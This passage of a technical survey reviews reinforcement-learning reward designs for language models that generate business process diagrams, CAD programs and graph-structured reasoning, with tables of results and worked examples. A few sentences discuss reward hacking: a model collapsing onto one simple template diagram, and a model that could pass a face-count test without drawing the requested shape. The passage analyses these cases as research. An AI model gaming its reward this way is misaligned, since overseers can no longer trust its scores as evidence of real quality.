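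The results also depend on the starting model. Llama 3.2 3B scored 4.28% with a solver before training and 47.41% after the same training, about half the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score. Yuan and colleagues don't report an SFT-only version of Llama, so we don't know how much reinforcement learning contributed to that gain.

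## Business process diagrams: what happens when many quality scores are combined

GRAIN's reward adds two scores, one for the graph and one for the answer. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) combined 38 scores in one reward for models that turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. They varied the weights of the scores, the penalty for invalid output and the starting model.

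### A split and its join

Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) is the standard notation for process diagrams. Circles stand for events such as the start and end, rectangles for tasks, and diamonds for gateways, where the path splits or joins. Arrows give the order. A small order process could look like this:

```
start → Receive order → split ─┬→ Pack goods ───┬→ join → Ship order → end
                               └→ Send invoice ─┘
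```

Both gateways here are parallel, so either task can happen first, or both can happen at the same time, and the join waits for both before the order ships. With exclusive gateways, only one of the two tasks would happen. If the join were missing and both arrows led straight to "Ship order", the order would ship twice, because BPMN starts a task once for each branch that reaches it. Lauer, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models*, tested 17 open models and found that many often leave out the matching join.

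### Same shape, different behaviour

The arrows in a diagram don't fully determine its behaviour, and diagrams with different arrows can behave alike. *Specializing large language models for process modeling via reinforcement learning* (Berti, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares behaviour using footprints. A footprint records which tasks can directly follow which, and which pairs can happen in either order.

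In the order process, receiving comes before packing and invoicing, and both come before shipping, which gives four fixed-order relations. Packing and invoicing can happen in either order, which adds two more relations, one for each direction. The table shows scores for three altered versions compared with the original. Edge F1 compares the arrows and ignores gateway type, while footprint similarity is the Jaccard index of the relations.

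| Change to the order process | Edge F1 | Footprint similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Both gateways become exclusive | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| No split gateway, two arrows leave "Receive order" | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| No gateways, packing always comes before invoicing | 0.31 | 0.29 |

In the first version, some customers never get an invoice, even though every arrow is correct. The second behaves exactly like the original, because BPMN starts every branch when several plain arrows leave a task. Footprints also miss some differences in behavior. A process that chooses between "pack, then invoice" and "invoice, then pack" has the same footprint as the original, although it can never pack and invoice at the same time.

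### Thirty-eight scores in one reward

The models that Rombach and colleagues trained write each diagram as compact JSON, which a program translates into a BPMN file. The reward for an output is

$$R=\begin{cases}p & \text{if the output is invalid}\\ w_1 q_1+w_2 q_2+w_3 q_3 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An output is valid if the program can parse and translate it and the diagram has at least two elements. The weights add up to 1, and the penalty $p$ is −1 or 0.

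Syntactic quality, $q_1$, is the average score on 16 rules. For example, every split needs a matching join, and every task needs exactly one arrow in and one out. Pragmatic quality, $q_2$, averages 15 complexity measures, such as the number of nodes and the depth of nesting, and is meant to measure how easy the diagram is to read. Semantic quality, $q_3$, averages seven similarities to a reference diagram. Three compare labels and their surroundings, two compare structure (graph edit distance, and the share of common nodes and edges), and two compare the order in which things happen.

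With equal weights, each of the seven similarities makes up 1/21 of the reward, so the four that compare structure and order with the reference together make up only 19%. The syntactic rules also concern connections, but a diagram of the wrong process can satisfy all of them.

The pragmatic part can penalize a faithful diagram. Each measure gives a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, using thresholds from earlier research. Two gateways are enough to lower the score for gateway count from 1 to 0.75, and a single two-way parallel split lowers the score for parallelism from 1 to 0.25. The order process would score higher on both measures if its tasks were in a straight line.

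Lauer and colleagues asked five expert consultants to model nine processes. The consultants' diagrams scored lower on average than Llama 3.3 70B's for pragmatic quality (0.74 against 0.88) but were slightly closer to the reference diagrams (0.52 against 0.50). Lauer and colleagues note that nobody has validated the equal-weight averages against expert judgement.

Rombach and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on 1,552 examples in German and English, and tested them on 105 other descriptions. For each model, they combined six versions of the reward with two starting points (with and without supervised fine-tuning) and two decoding methods, for a total of 48 configurations. They used Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Zheng, Liu and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name. GSPO compares outputs within a group as GRPO does, but measures and clips the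 change in probability for the whole output instead of for each token.

### What reinforcement learning changed

The table compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning with equal weights and a penalty of −1. The quality scores are averages over valid diagrams only.

| Training | Valid, of 105 | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 36 | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 |
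| Llama, SFT and reinforcement learning | 102 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 |
| Qwen, SFT | 78 | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 |
| Qwen, SFT and reinforcement learning | 101 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 |

Rombach and colleagues tested the differences on descriptions for which both versions of a model wrote a valid diagram. Llama gained 0.139 in pragmatic quality, 0.092 in syntactic quality (about one and a half more rules per diagram) and 0.030 in semantic quality. Qwen gained 0.116 in pragmatic quality and 0.032 in syntactic quality. Its semantic score fell by 0.018, which could be due to chance.

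These comparisons leave out the largest change, which is that Llama produced almost three times as many valid diagrams. If an invalid output counted as 0, Llama's average semantic score would rise from 0.19 to 0.58 and Qwen's from 0.44 to 0.55.

Some of the pragmatic gain probably makes up for a loss during SFT, since the same two models scored about 0.89 without tuning in the earlier benchmark by Lauer and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the models in that benchmark wrote BPMN's own XML format and had one chance to correct invalid files.

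The outputs also became much more uniform. For Llama, the standard deviation of the pragmatic score fell from 0.085 to 0.013. Rombach and colleagues see this as a practical advantage, since a company needs a reliably good model. But a one-step change in just one of the 15 measures moves the score by 0.017, so the typical diagram differed from the average by less than that. The test descriptions vary in complexity, so faithful diagrams should vary too. The low spread may mean that the model draws nearly every process at the same level of simplicity.

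### Equal and unequal weights

Three versions of the reward give one kind of quality three times the weight of each of the others. All models in this table started from SFT.

| Reward | Llama: syntactic / pragmatic / semantic | Valid | Qwen: syntactic / pragmatic / semantic | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.926 / 0.934 / 0.594 | 102 | 0.888 / 0.923 / 0.567 | 101 |
| Syntactic × 3 | 0.662 / 0.884 / 0.551 | 82 | 0.881 / 0.930 / 0.585 | 99 |
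| Pragmatic × 3 | 0.871 / 0.813 / 0.593 | 82 | 0.812 / 0.946 / 0.592 | 102 |
| Semantic × 3 | 0.801 / 0.822 / 0.564 | 38 | 0.816 / 0.962 / 0.548 | 92 |

For Llama, giving extra weight to any kind of quality lowered the score for that quality. Syntactic quality fell the most, from 0.926 to 0.662. The model ended up producing a narrow range of diagrams that broke many rules, whatever the description.

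The syntax-heavy formula would give the average valid diagram from the equal-weight model 0.86, compared with 0.68 for the average valid diagram from the model trained on the syntax-heavy formula. Training therefore failed to find diagrams that its own reward would have scored higher. Rombach and colleagues suggest that when one score dominates and the four outputs in a group barely differ on it, the ranking within the group is mostly noise.

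The Llama model with extra semantic weight seems to have a different problem. Its scores and its number of valid outputs (38) are close to those of the SFT model it started from, so it may have learned very little.

Qwen responded better to the weights. Emphasising pragmatic quality raised the pragmatic score by 0.023, but the syntactic score fell by 0.079. Emphasising semantic quality lowered the semantic score by 0.019 and raised the pragmatic score by 0.038. Drawing simpler diagrams is probably the easiest way to increase the reward, since it requires no knowledge of BPMN's rules or of the process.

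However, each result comes from a single training run. Rombach and colleagues inadvertently tested how much runs vary by programming the equal-weight reward in two mathematically identical versions. With SFT, Llama's syntactic score was 0.926 under one version and 0.869 under the other. Without SFT, one version produced 88 valid diagrams with a syntactic score of 0.664, and the other produced 39 with a score of 0.839. Some of the differences between weightings could therefore be due to chance.

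Equal weights also lose their advantage for Llama without SFT, where tripling the semantic weight improved all three scores (to 0.867, 0.935 and 0.588) over the equal-weight version in the table and produced more valid diagrams (93 against 88). For Qwen without SFT, the same change produced the highest syntactic score in the study, 0.928. Equal weights look like a sensible default, but the claim in the paper's abstract that they "consistently" do better is too strong.

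### The penalty and the starting point

Removing the penalty for invalid outputs made no measurable difference to Llama. Qwen's syntactic score fell from 0.888 to 0.750 and its semantic score from 0.567 to 0.547, while its pragmatic score rose from 0.923 to 0.964. Without SFT, Qwen's syntactic score also fell when the penalty was removed, from 0.875 to 0.784, so the syntactic drop is less likely to be an accident of one run.

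After SFT, only 36 of Llama's 105 outputs were valid, compared with 78 for Qwen. These counts contradict Rombach and colleagues' explanation for the difference between the models, which is that Llama already wrote valid diagrams reliably after SFT, so the penalty had nothing to correct.

They also argue that the penalty keeps Qwen's diagrams varied, because different descriptions need different valid structures. This doesn't fit the results well either. Without the penalty, Qwen used nearly the same structure for every description, yet 104 of its 105 outputs were valid, three more than with the penalty.

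The way GSPO calculates advantages suggests another explanation. Suppose three valid outputs in a group receive rewards of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and the fourth is invalid.

| Penalty | Invalid output | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.72 | 0.42, 0.57, 0.73 |
| −1 | −1.73 | 0.51, 0.58, 0.64 |

The penalty barely changes the invalid output's advantage, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, but it shrinks the gap between the valid outputs' advantages by more than half. This may slow the drift towards whichever diagram scores slightly better, often the simplest one, though the study doesn't test that effect.

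Starting from SFT mattered much more for Llama than for Qwen. With equal weights, Llama's syntactic score was 0.262 higher when it started from SFT, although the gap between the averages was only 0.03 with the other version of the same reward. Qwen's syntactic and pragmatic scores were about the same with and without SFT, and its semantic score was 0.032 higher without it. Rombach and colleagues suggest that Qwen could already write the required format, so SFT mainly tied it to the patterns in the training diagrams.

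### What the collapsed diagrams look like

Without the penalty, Qwen's syntactic scores had a standard deviation of only 0.002. Rombach and colleagues describe the result as a single template, which the model used for both simple and complicated processes. The template was a small, simple diagram that satisfied about 12 of the 16 rules and got nearly full marks for readability.

It is odd that such a simple diagram fails four rules. This is possibly because several rules are percentages, such as the share of splits with a matching join, and these are undefined for a diagram with no splits. If the program counts undefined scores as 0, a straight-line process would lose marks without breaking any rule. Rombach and colleagues don't say which rules the template fails.

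The template should have scored clearly lower on semantic quality when compared with the reference, but its score was only 0.02 below that of the more varied diagrams. With a difference this small, semantic quality has little influence on which outputs training reinforces.

Under the equal-weight formula, a valid template diagram scored 0.754 on average, while diagrams from the model trained with the penalty scored 0.793. Rombach and colleagues liken the template to reward hacking, but it wasn't the best way to exploit the reward, so the model that produced it seems to have become stuck on it.

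They also tried constrained decoding, which blocked any token that would break the JSON format. It had no clear effect on the best models, whose output was already well-formed. For weaker models, it somewhat increased the share of valid outputs but didn't repair poor diagrams. Correct JSON can still describe an illegal process, such as one that connects two organisations with a sequence arrow where BPMN requires a message.

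### One reward at a time: POWL

Berti and colleagues had already used reinforcement learning for process models, with rewards based on structure, behaviour and a language model's judgement. They mostly used one reward at a time instead of averaging them.

Their model writes a short Python program that builds a process in the Partially Ordered Workflow Language (POWL). POWL has operators for choices and loops, and a partial order that defines which steps must come before others. Steps with no defined order can run in parallel, so the order process needs no gateways. It only needs receiving to come before packing and invoicing, and both of those to come before shipping. *Process Modeling With Large Language Models* (2024) uses POWL as an intermediate language because it can express many kinds of process and guarantees soundness, which roughly means that a process can always finish properly.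 A program can then convert the result to BPMN.

Berti and colleagues trained a small open coding model on 1,000 descriptions and tested it on 312 others, with four outputs for each. A validity gate gives the lowest reward to programs that don't run or that misuse POWL. In the first stage, a language model grades the outputs for correctness and completeness. In the second, the reward is based on footprint similarity to a reference. This second reward mainly measures behaviour, whereas the two order measures in the BPMN reward make up less than 10% of that reward. Tasks are also easier to match here because the descriptions list the activities by name.

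| Training | Outputs with the lowest reward, of 1,248 |
|---|---|
| None | 889 |
| SFT | 328 |
| Judge reward, no SFT | 152 |
| Judge reward, then footprints | 4 |
| Blend of activities, code quality and footprints, no SFT | 831 |

Training with the blended reward barely improved the model, although the judge reward worked well from the same starting point. Berti and colleagues conclude that the model first needs frequent feedback to learn to write valid programs, and can then learn precise behaviour. They didn't try the blend after the judge stage, so it might still work once a model writes valid programs.

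They could also control complexity directly. Rewarding larger footprints raised the median number of relations from 15 to 240 but lowered quality somewhat, while rewarding smaller ones cut the maximum from 199 to 20.

This model may also oversimplify, since its median is 15 relations, compared with 24 for the untrained model. One of the printed descriptions has 15 activities. A straight chain of 15 activities has 14 relations, and a chain with one two-way choice has 15. If most test descriptions are about that long, the typical output is nearly a straight line. However, the count for the reference models isn't reported, so the simpler outputs could be right, and the trained model's diagram for the 15-activity description does contain parallel branches.

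On ProMoAI, an outside benchmark of 20 descriptions, the trained model had an average F-score of 0.584 for reproducing recorded runs of each process. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much larger model without this training, averaged 0.393. When only the best of four attempts was counted, the larger model was slightly ahead (0.754 against 0.734), so the training mainly made good results more frequent.

Berti and colleagues also say that their best-of-four score matches GPT-4o's average of about 0.74, but the two figures may not be comparable. The researchers count 25 failed outputs for GPT-4o. If those are among its 80 attempts and score 0, its average over all 80 can't be above 0.69.

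## Solid parts in CAD: rewards from topological invariants

Like rewards based on process footprints, rewards in computer-aided design (CAD) can compare what an output produces instead of how it is written. In text-to-CAD, a model turns a description of a part into a short program. A geometry engine called a CAD kernel runs the program and returns a solid, along with its volume, faces, edges, and a record of which faces meet.

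Many programs build the same solid. These two, for the Python library CadQuery, both make a plate 40 millimetres square and 10 thick, with a 10-millimetre hole through the middle:

```python
cq.Workplane().box(40, 40, 10, centered=(True, True, False)).faces(">Z").workplane().hole(10)
cq.Workplane().rect(40, 40).circle(5).extrude(10)
```

Two CAD programs can produce the same block with a hole through it. One might drill the hole in a solid block, while the other draws a square with a circle inside it and extrudes the outline. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one program would penalise the other, so reinforcement learning rewards usually compare the finished shapes.

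### Five invariants behind a volume gate

A single-author student report from a Stanford course tested a reward made almost entirely of invariants. The student trained Qwen3.5-9B with SFT and then GRPO, using the reward

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the program fails or builds no solid}\\ 0.1\,e^{-\epsilon_V} & \text{if } \epsilon_V>0.05\\ \frac{1}{7}\,(2r_1+r_2+r_3+1.5r_4+1.5r_5) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

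Here $\epsilon_V$ is the relative error in volume, and the five scores compare these properties with the reference:

- **Through-holes ($r_1$):** the score is 1 if the number of holes that pass right through the part is correct, and 0 otherwise. Mathematicians call this number the solid's first Betti number.
- **Second-smallest eigenvalue ($r_2$):** the program builds a graph with a node for each face and an edge between faces that meet, then computes its Laplacian. This eigenvalue is small when some faces are only loosely connected to the rest. It is 2 for the plate and would be 4 without the hole.
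- **Largest eigenvalue ($r_3$):** this tends to grow with the number of neighbours of the best-connected face. It is 7 for the plate and would be 6 without the hole.
- **Surface types ($r_4$):** this compares the counts of flat, cylindrical and other faces. The plate has six flat faces and one cylindrical one.
- **Inertia ($r_5$):** this compares how the material is distributed around the part's centre, after adjusting for volume.

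The gate makes the reward change sharply at its threshold. A solid whose volume is off by 4.9% can earn up to 1, while one that is off by 5.1% earns less than 0.1. Once the volume error is below the threshold, the model gets no direct reward for reducing it further.

### Small gains after strong fine-tuning

The student tested the model on 256 descriptions.

| Measure | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then GRPO |
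|---|---|---|---|
| Valid solid | 0% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Correct number of through-holes | 0% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Volume within 5% | 0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Average reward, scored solids | – | 0.884 | 0.869 |
| Average volume error, scored solids | – | 4.8% | 5.6% |

The untrained model wrote explanations or malformed Python, so much of the gain from SFT came from learning the required format. GRPO then added four valid solids and lost none. Bootstrap resampling of the test descriptions gave a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points for this 1.6-point gain.

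The average reward fell mostly because it now includes the newly valid solids, which scored poorly. On descriptions for which both models built a scored solid, the reward changed by only −0.004, and the 95% interval included zero. The newly valid solids could also account for the whole rise in volume error if their volumes were wrong by about 50% on average. If each failure counts as −1, as in training, the average reward rose slightly, from about 0.65 to 0.66.

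SFT had also left little room for the reward to improve the model. Of the 224 valid solids after SFT, 222 had the correct number of through-holes, so the score with the largest weight was nearly always 1 and probably seldom differed between outputs in a GRPO group.

The run was short, with 600 steps and four samples per description. Longer training might have produced larger gains, but the student didn't test this.

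### Different shapes with the same invariants

The student attributes this to aliasing, where different shapes share the same values. If the model drills the plate's hole 10 millimetres from the centre, the volume, number of holes, face graph and surface types stay the same. Only the inertia score can change, and the moments of inertia change by less than 4%. Even if that score fell to 0, the total reward would be 0.79.

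The test results include errors of this general kind. After SFT, at least 16 solids had the correct number of through-holes but a volume that was off by more than 5%. The volume gate catches these errors, but no part of the reward directly checks a feature's position.

*EvoCAD* (2025) uses a related invariant, the Euler characteristic, to evaluate generated parts. For a single solid without internal cavities, the Euler characteristic of the surface is 2 minus twice the number of through-holes, so this invariant has the same limitation.

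### Comparing volumes and surfaces

Published CAD studies mostly reward geometric agreement, which, unlike topological invariants, depends on position. In *cadrille*, Kolodiazhnyi, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rebuild parts from images or points sampled on their surfaces. The reward is ten times the volume overlap (the IoU of the two solids), or −10 if the program is invalid. They trained with this reward on parts that the SFT model reconstructed poorly. The table shows average overlap for reconstruction from images.

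| Training | DeepCAD | Fusion360 | CC3D (real scans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on computer-generated parts | 86.1% | 77.6% | 56.1% |
| SFT with human-designed parts added | 85.6% | 75.2% | 53.1% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on human-designed parts | 92.2% | 84.6% | 65.0% |

Reinforcement learning added 6 to 9 points. It needs only finished shapes, so training could include Fusion360 parts without matching Python programs. Adding human-designed parts to SFT made the results worse, which suggests that extra data alone doesn't explain the gain.

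Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CAD-Coder*, worked from text, as the student did. Their main reward uses the Chamfer distance between points sampled from the predicted surface $P$ and the reference surface $Q$:

$$\text{CD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\min_{y\in Q}\lVert x-y\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{y\in Q}\min_{x\in P}\lVert x-y\rVert^2$$

The reward is 1 for a distance below 0.00001, falls linearly to 0.01 at a distance of 0.5, and is 0 for larger distances or programs that don't run. GRPO cut the average distance from 74.55 to 17.34 (in thousandths), and adding 1,500 examples of step-by-step reasoning before GRPO cut it to 6.54. The median fell much less, from 0.33 to 0.20 and then 0.17, so the largest improvements came from parts that had been badly wrong.

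These gains are far larger than the student's, but SFT used only 8,000 examples while GRPO used 150,000 descriptions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect. When Guan and colleagues trained with the geometric reward but without the format reward, the model began writing invalid programs after about 200 steps and training broke down.

Other projects use similar measures. *Ortho2CAD* (2026) rewards plain volume overlap, and *Towards High-Fidelity CAD Generation via LLM-Driven Program Generation* (2026) rewards a small Chamfer distance. *ReCAD* (2025) uses the lower of two scores as its reward, one for volume overlap and one for the similarity of rendered images, so an output has to do well on both to earn a high reward.

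### Adding topology to volume overlap

Zhang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Rethinking Human Intent-to-CAD*, combine overlap with what they call a topological consistency reward. Their system, HiCAD, builds parts from sketches, text or both. For a valid solid, the reward is

$$R=0.2\cdot\frac{1}{1+\text{GED}}+0.8\cdot\text{IoU}$$

where GED is the edit distance between the two face graphs. An invalid program gets −0.1. The table applies three rewards to faulty versions of the plate, assuming that each graph edit costs 1. Some values for the student's reward are lower bounds because the report doesn't give the scales of the eigenvalue and inertia scores.

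| Error | Volume overlap | Student's reward | HiCAD's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hole moved by 10 mm | 0.90 | at least 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Hole missing | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Square hole of the same area | 0.99 | at least 0.64 | 0.81 |

Overlap alone scores a part with the hole missing higher than one with the hole in the wrong place, much as edge F1 scores a missing edge higher than a reversed one. HiCAD's topology term reverses that order. It also penalises the square hole, which barely affects the overlap but has four flat walls instead of one curved one.

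Comparing face graphs can also penalise a correct shape, because programs that build the same solid may divide its surface into different faces. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its face-based score, which can fall below 1 for identical geometry.

Reinforcement learning after SFT raised HiCAD's overlap by 1.6 to 3.6 points, depending on the input. With text alone, overlap rose from 71.9% to 73.8%, and invalid programs fell from 0.95% to 0.30%. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version without the topology term, and they measured only overlap, distance and validity, so their results can't show whether the term improved the topology.

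### When richer comparisons fail

*CADENA* (Kabisov, Savrasov et al., 2026) compares rewards more cleanly. Its model receives the target shape as a triangle mesh and rebuilds it one operation at a time. Two runs started from the same SFT model, one rewarded for volume overlap and the other for a surface-matching score. A point on one surface matches if the other surface has a nearby point facing in nearly the same direction. This score distinguishes a curved wall from a flat one, which overlap does poorly. The table shows results for 1,000 mechanical parts.

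| Reward | Volume overlap | Surface match | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 80.3% | 68.6% | 4.9% |
| Volume overlap | 87.5% | 70.3% | 0.3% |
| Surface match | 75.9% | 72.9% | 2.0% |

Training with the surface reward raised the surface score but lowered overlap, and the same happened on two other test sets. One possible reason is the score's distance tolerance, which is 5% of the part's size. A wall can be slightly out of place and still match completely, so the reward does little to correct small errors in position. The student's volume gate has a similar weakness.

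Kabisov and colleagues therefore used overlap for their main model. After about 20,000 updates, with 32 candidates for each operation, the model reached 87.6% overlap on 3,396 mechanical parts, compared with 73.9% after SFT. This is strong evidence that a geometric reward can improve precision when training is long enough, although a model given the target shape has an easier task than one given a description.

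In *ConCAD*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a training run about as short as the student's, with 800 updates and four samples per image. All versions in the table started from the same SFT model. The last column measures how many geometric relations the solid preserves, such as two cylinders sharing an axis.

| Reward, in addition to validity | Volume overlap | Relations preserved |
|---|---|---|
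| None (SFT only) | 0.717 | 0.903 |
| Overlap | 0.700 | 0.897 |
| Relations in the code | 0.654 | 0.908 |
| Overlap and relations in the solid | 0.702 | 0.910 |
| Overlap and relations in the code | 0.734 | 0.913 |

Rewarding overlap alone did slightly worse than SFT, and adding a check on the solid's relations hardly changed the overlap. The best reward instead searched the program's text for patterns found in the reference program, such as mirroring and repeated features. This is surprising, because a program can build the right solid without using the same commands.

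Zhai and colleagues attribute the result to feedback on programs that don't run, which a shape-based reward can't compare. However, only 1% of the SFT model's test programs failed. Their explanation works only if failures were more common during training, which is possible because training used more varied sampling and parts with more constraints. The differences are also small, and Zhai and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

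The starting model also seems to matter, since a short run can improve geometry when SFT leaves more room for improvement. On the harder Zero2CAD parts, SFT reached an overlap of only 0.443, and the best reward raised it to 0.507. The share of invalid programs stayed at 23%, so the gain came from better shapes rather than more valid programs.

### Checking the request instead of a reference

As in circuit design, one request can have many good answers. *PhyCAD* (2026) checks each program against the request itself, in three stages. A program reaches level 1 if it builds a valid solid, level 2 if the solid also has the required dimensions and features, and level 3 if it also passes a simulation of the specified loads. The dimension check covers only the part's overall size, so a part with a misplaced hole could reach level 2, though it might fail the simulation if the hole weakened it.

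More specific tests can cover more of a request. *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* (2026) describes executable checks written for individual prompts. One check for a five-pointed star with some thickness requires at least 12 faces, for the ten sides, the top and the bottom. The tests scored 0.848 on ROC-AUC, which measures how well a metric separates good outputs from bad ones, compared with 0.674 for Chamfer distance. These scores are for evaluation, and a model trained on such tests could still learn to satisfy the face count without drawing a star.

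## Rewarding the shape of a model's reasoning

Some researchers apply topology rewards to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They treat each step, or each kind of step, as a node and connect the steps that depend on or follow each other. A problem can have many good solutions, so there is usually no reference graph, and the rewards score general properties, such as whether every step leads towards the answer. They don't check the content of the reasoning, whereas Circuit-Think compares it with the netlist. Researchers who use these rewards assume that well-shaped reasoning produces correct answers more often.

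### Labelled steps and five graph scores

In the Graph Reasoning Paradigm, which Liu and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, a model writes its reasoning as a graph. Each node has a number, a list of parent nodes, some text and a label for the step's role: stating known facts, generating a new step, aggregating several steps, refining a step, reflecting on earlier work, reasoning backwards from the goal, or drawing an analogy. The model learns this format by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 52,000 mathematics and programming examples.

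The reinforcement learning method, PASC-GRPO, adds five scores to the reward for a correct answer. Each ranges from 0 to 1.

- **Label format:** this checks that labels fit the graph. For example, a known fact must have no parents, and an aggregating step must have at least two.
- **Connectivity:** this is 1 divided by the number of separate pieces in the graph.
- **Reachability:** this is 1 if a path leads from the known facts to the answer, and 0 otherwise.
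- **Useful share:** this is the share of the text in steps that lie on a path from the known facts to the answer.
- **Reverse search:** a program works backwards from the answer and calculates the share of steps it can reach.

The five-node example (A→B, B→C, B→D, C→E and D→E) can serve as a reasoning graph in which A is a known fact and E aggregates C and D into the answer. The table assumes that all steps are equally long. It also assumes equal weights for the five scores, because Liu and colleagues don't give the weights.

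| Graph | Format | Connectivity | Reachability | Useful share | Reverse search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D→E missing | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| A→B missing | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

If step C contained an arithmetic error, all five scores would stay the same.

### Stratified clipping

Adding these scores to the answer reward can reinforce wrong answers. In ordinary GRPO, a wrong answer with a tidy graph can still get a positive advantage. Stratified clipping prevents this by comparing graph scores separately among correct and wrong answers:

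$$A_i=\begin{cases}(1-\bar r)+\max(0,\ g_i-\bar g_{\text{correct}}) & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ -\bar r+\min(0,\ g_i-\bar g_{\text{wrong}}) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the share of correct answers in the group, $g_i$ is the output's graph score, and the two $\bar g$ values are the average graph scores of the correct and wrong outputs. A good graph can raise a correct answer's advantage, and a poor one can lower a wrong answer's advantage. The table applies both methods to a group of four outputs.

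| Output | Answer | Graph score | Total reward | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, fairly tidy | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Correct, untidy | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, tidy | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.19 | −0.50 |
| Wrong, unparseable | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.67 | −1.00 |

Under GRPO, training would reinforce the wrong but tidy output, because the unparseable output lowers the average to 0.9. With stratified clipping, the wrong but tidy output gets an advantage of −0.5, however good its graph is. SpatialThinker handles a similar problem by counting box accuracy only when the answer is correct. Stratified clipping also uses the graph scores of wrong answers, so if all four answers are wrong, those with below-average graphs still get negative advantages.

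### What the graph scores add

The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B-Base on three mathematics benchmarks. AIME24 is the hardest.

| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.08% | 38.12% | 10.00% |
| SFT on ordinary reasoning | 76.45% | 67.80% | 31.50% |
| SFT on graphs | 81.60% | 75.00% | 40.00% |
| GRPO | 88.75% | 79.85% | 43.80% |
| PASC-GRPO | 91.20% | 82.50% | 46.67% |
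| PASC-GRPO without stratified clipping | 84.15% | 76.20% | 32.50% |
| PASC-GRPO without reachability | 87.45% | 79.30% | 40.15% |
| PASC-GRPO without reachability or reverse search | 83.12% | 76.55% | 35.80% |

Writing the SFT examples as graphs added 5 to 9 points. But the graph examples were also checked for coherence, and a language model rewrote those that failed, so cleaner examples may account for some of the gain.

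PASC-GRPO scored 2 to 3 points higher than ordinary GRPO. Liu and colleagues don't say whether the GRPO baseline started from the graph-trained model, so the graph scores may not explain the whole difference. Without stratified clipping, PASC-GRPO did worse than ordinary GRPO, and on AIME24 it also did worse than SFT on graphs. The version with clipping but without reachability or reverse search did worse than GRPO too. Its remaining scores favour neat, compact graphs, which may discourage work that a hard problem needs. Liu and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

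The scores had a clearer effect on length. Without the connectivity and useful-share scores, the average AIME24 solution grew from 7,040 to 22,500 tokens, while accuracy fell from 46.67% to 43.25%. On MATH500, length rose from 1,260 to 1,920 tokens and accuracy changed by less than a point. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (Yuan, 2026) also reports 42% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Its method prunes weak branches from the training examples and then uses GRPO with a length penalty.

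In programming, PASC-GRPO added only 0.5 to 2.2 points to the 8-billion-parameter model's scores after SFT.

### SARL and small-world structure

*SARL* (March 2026) trains a model on the shape of its reasoning alone, without checking answers. Its reward favours small-world graphs, in which a node's neighbours tend to be connected to each other and any two nodes are only a few steps apart.

The model writes ordinary text, so a program has to build the graph, which the developers call a reasoning map. The program splits the text into steps, and a second model turns each step into an embedding of its meaning. The program groups similar steps into clusters. For mathematics, the number of clusters is about the square root of the number of steps. Each cluster is a node and is meant to represent one kind of activity, such as planning, calculation or checking. Two clusters are connected if a step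 in one directly follows a step in the other, so the edges record the order of the text and don't show whether one step depends on another.

The reward is

$$\text{SR}=\frac{C}{2}+\frac{1}{1+L}$$

$C$ is calculated by finding, for each node with at least two neighbours, the share of pairs of its neighbours that are connected, then averaging these shares. $L$ is the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. A chain of three clusters has $C=0$ and $L=4/3$, so its reward is 0.43. If all the clusters are connected to each other, $C$ and $L$ are both 1 and the reward reaches its maximum of 1.

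One of the paper's examples shows both cases. Before training, the model spent 8 of its 11 steps on checking, scored 0.43 and got the problem wrong. After training, it moved between four fully connected kinds of step, scored 1.0 and got the problem right with fewer tokens.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO on past AIME problems. EMPO and TTRL also train without access to correct answers. EMPO rewards low uncertainty, and TTRL rewards agreement with the most common answer.

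| Reward | AIME25 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 31.67% | 64.51% |
| Correct answers | 46.67% | 71.66% |
| EMPO | 44.58% | 71.45% |
| TTRL | 42.91% | 71.12% |
| SARL | 45.83% | 72.16% |
| SARL and correct answers, equal weights | 43.75% | 71.58% |

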